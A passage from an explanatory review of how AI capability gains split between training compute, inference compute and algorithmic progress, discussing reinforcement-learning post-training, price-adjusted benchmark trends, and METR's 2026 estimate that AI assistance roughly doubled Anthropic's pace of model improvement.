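All these shares count only training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that measured labour and capital don't explain. Algorithmic progress is likewise the increase in capability that training compute doesn't explain, so gains from any uncounted compute look like gains from better algorithms.

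Public estimates of training compute mostly cover pre-training, but developers now also spend compute afterwards on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and they adjust it to favour the attempts that succeed. Scher guessed that post-training added less than 10 percent for the great majority of models in the sample, but Grok 4 used much more. Reasoning models also use extra compute each time they answer a question, and no count of training compute includes this.

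An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new model performs as if its developer had used 100 times the training compute of the previous one. Pre-training compute grew 5-fold. Reinforcement learning, which the old model didn't have, used as much compute as the new model's pre-training, so total training compute grew 10-fold. The new model also uses far more compute per answer, which improves its results as much as tripling its training compute would.

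| What counts as compute | Growth credited to compute | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 5-fold | 35% |
| All training | 10-fold | 50% |
| All training and answering | 30-fold | 74% |

The model is the same in every row. The last row also requires a conversion rate between training compute, which a developer uses once, and the compute used to answer each question. No single rate exists, because longer reasoning helps much more on some tasks than others. Longer reasoning is also useful mainly because training methods taught the model to reason, so part of the gain belongs to compute and algorithms jointly.

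Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast benchmark scores improved over time, then repeated the calculation with the price of running the benchmark held fixed. Among models that offered the best score for their price, holding the price fixed lowered the estimated yearly improvement by 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, 15 percent on the mathematics benchmark and 19 percent on the software benchmark. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped more with mathematics and programming, without directly making answers more expensive.

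Price also reflects hardware and profit margins, so the 48 percent isn't a compute share either. The result also depends on which models are compared. Among the seven that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding the price fixed made no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few to show much. The cost of getting a record score on the three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, and a split based only on training compute leaves out all of that increase.

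### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Progress seems to have sped up after April 2024. In the data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. The researchers' method for detecting such changes also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

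The most detailed later study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of the capability index gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

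METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with research. This figure covers only the increase in speed, so it is not an estimate of the algorithmic share of progress. If the pace doubled, the increase makes up half of current progress, and AI help with research would account for 80 percent of that half, or 40 percent of the total. The remaining 60 percent could come from compute, human research or other sources.

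*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. As an illustration, if compute supplied half of the earlier pace and kept contributing the same amount, it would supply a quarter of a pace twice as fast. This example is not a result from METR, and it leaves out the compute that Anthropic's AI systems use while they help with research.

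Other publications from 2026 mostly reuse older rates:

- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10-fold growth in effective compute. Those inputs give compute a log share of 55 percent, which the paper doesn't state.
- *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress, which combines pre-training and catch-up estimates. The high end is relevant to its subject, the risk that dangerous models become cheap enough to train on small, unmonitored clusters. As a range for frontier progress, it would be misleading.
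- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives half the weight in its pooled efficiency rate to the 3.2-fold estimate from prices, so it isn't independent evidence for that estimate.

*AI software progress*, Epoch AI's page of its work on the subject, lists no new estimate of the split between compute and algorithms from the second half of the year. Its September 2026 entry ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on a rescaled version of the capability index, with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. These scores measure capability, but calculating a compute share for the models would also require their training compute.
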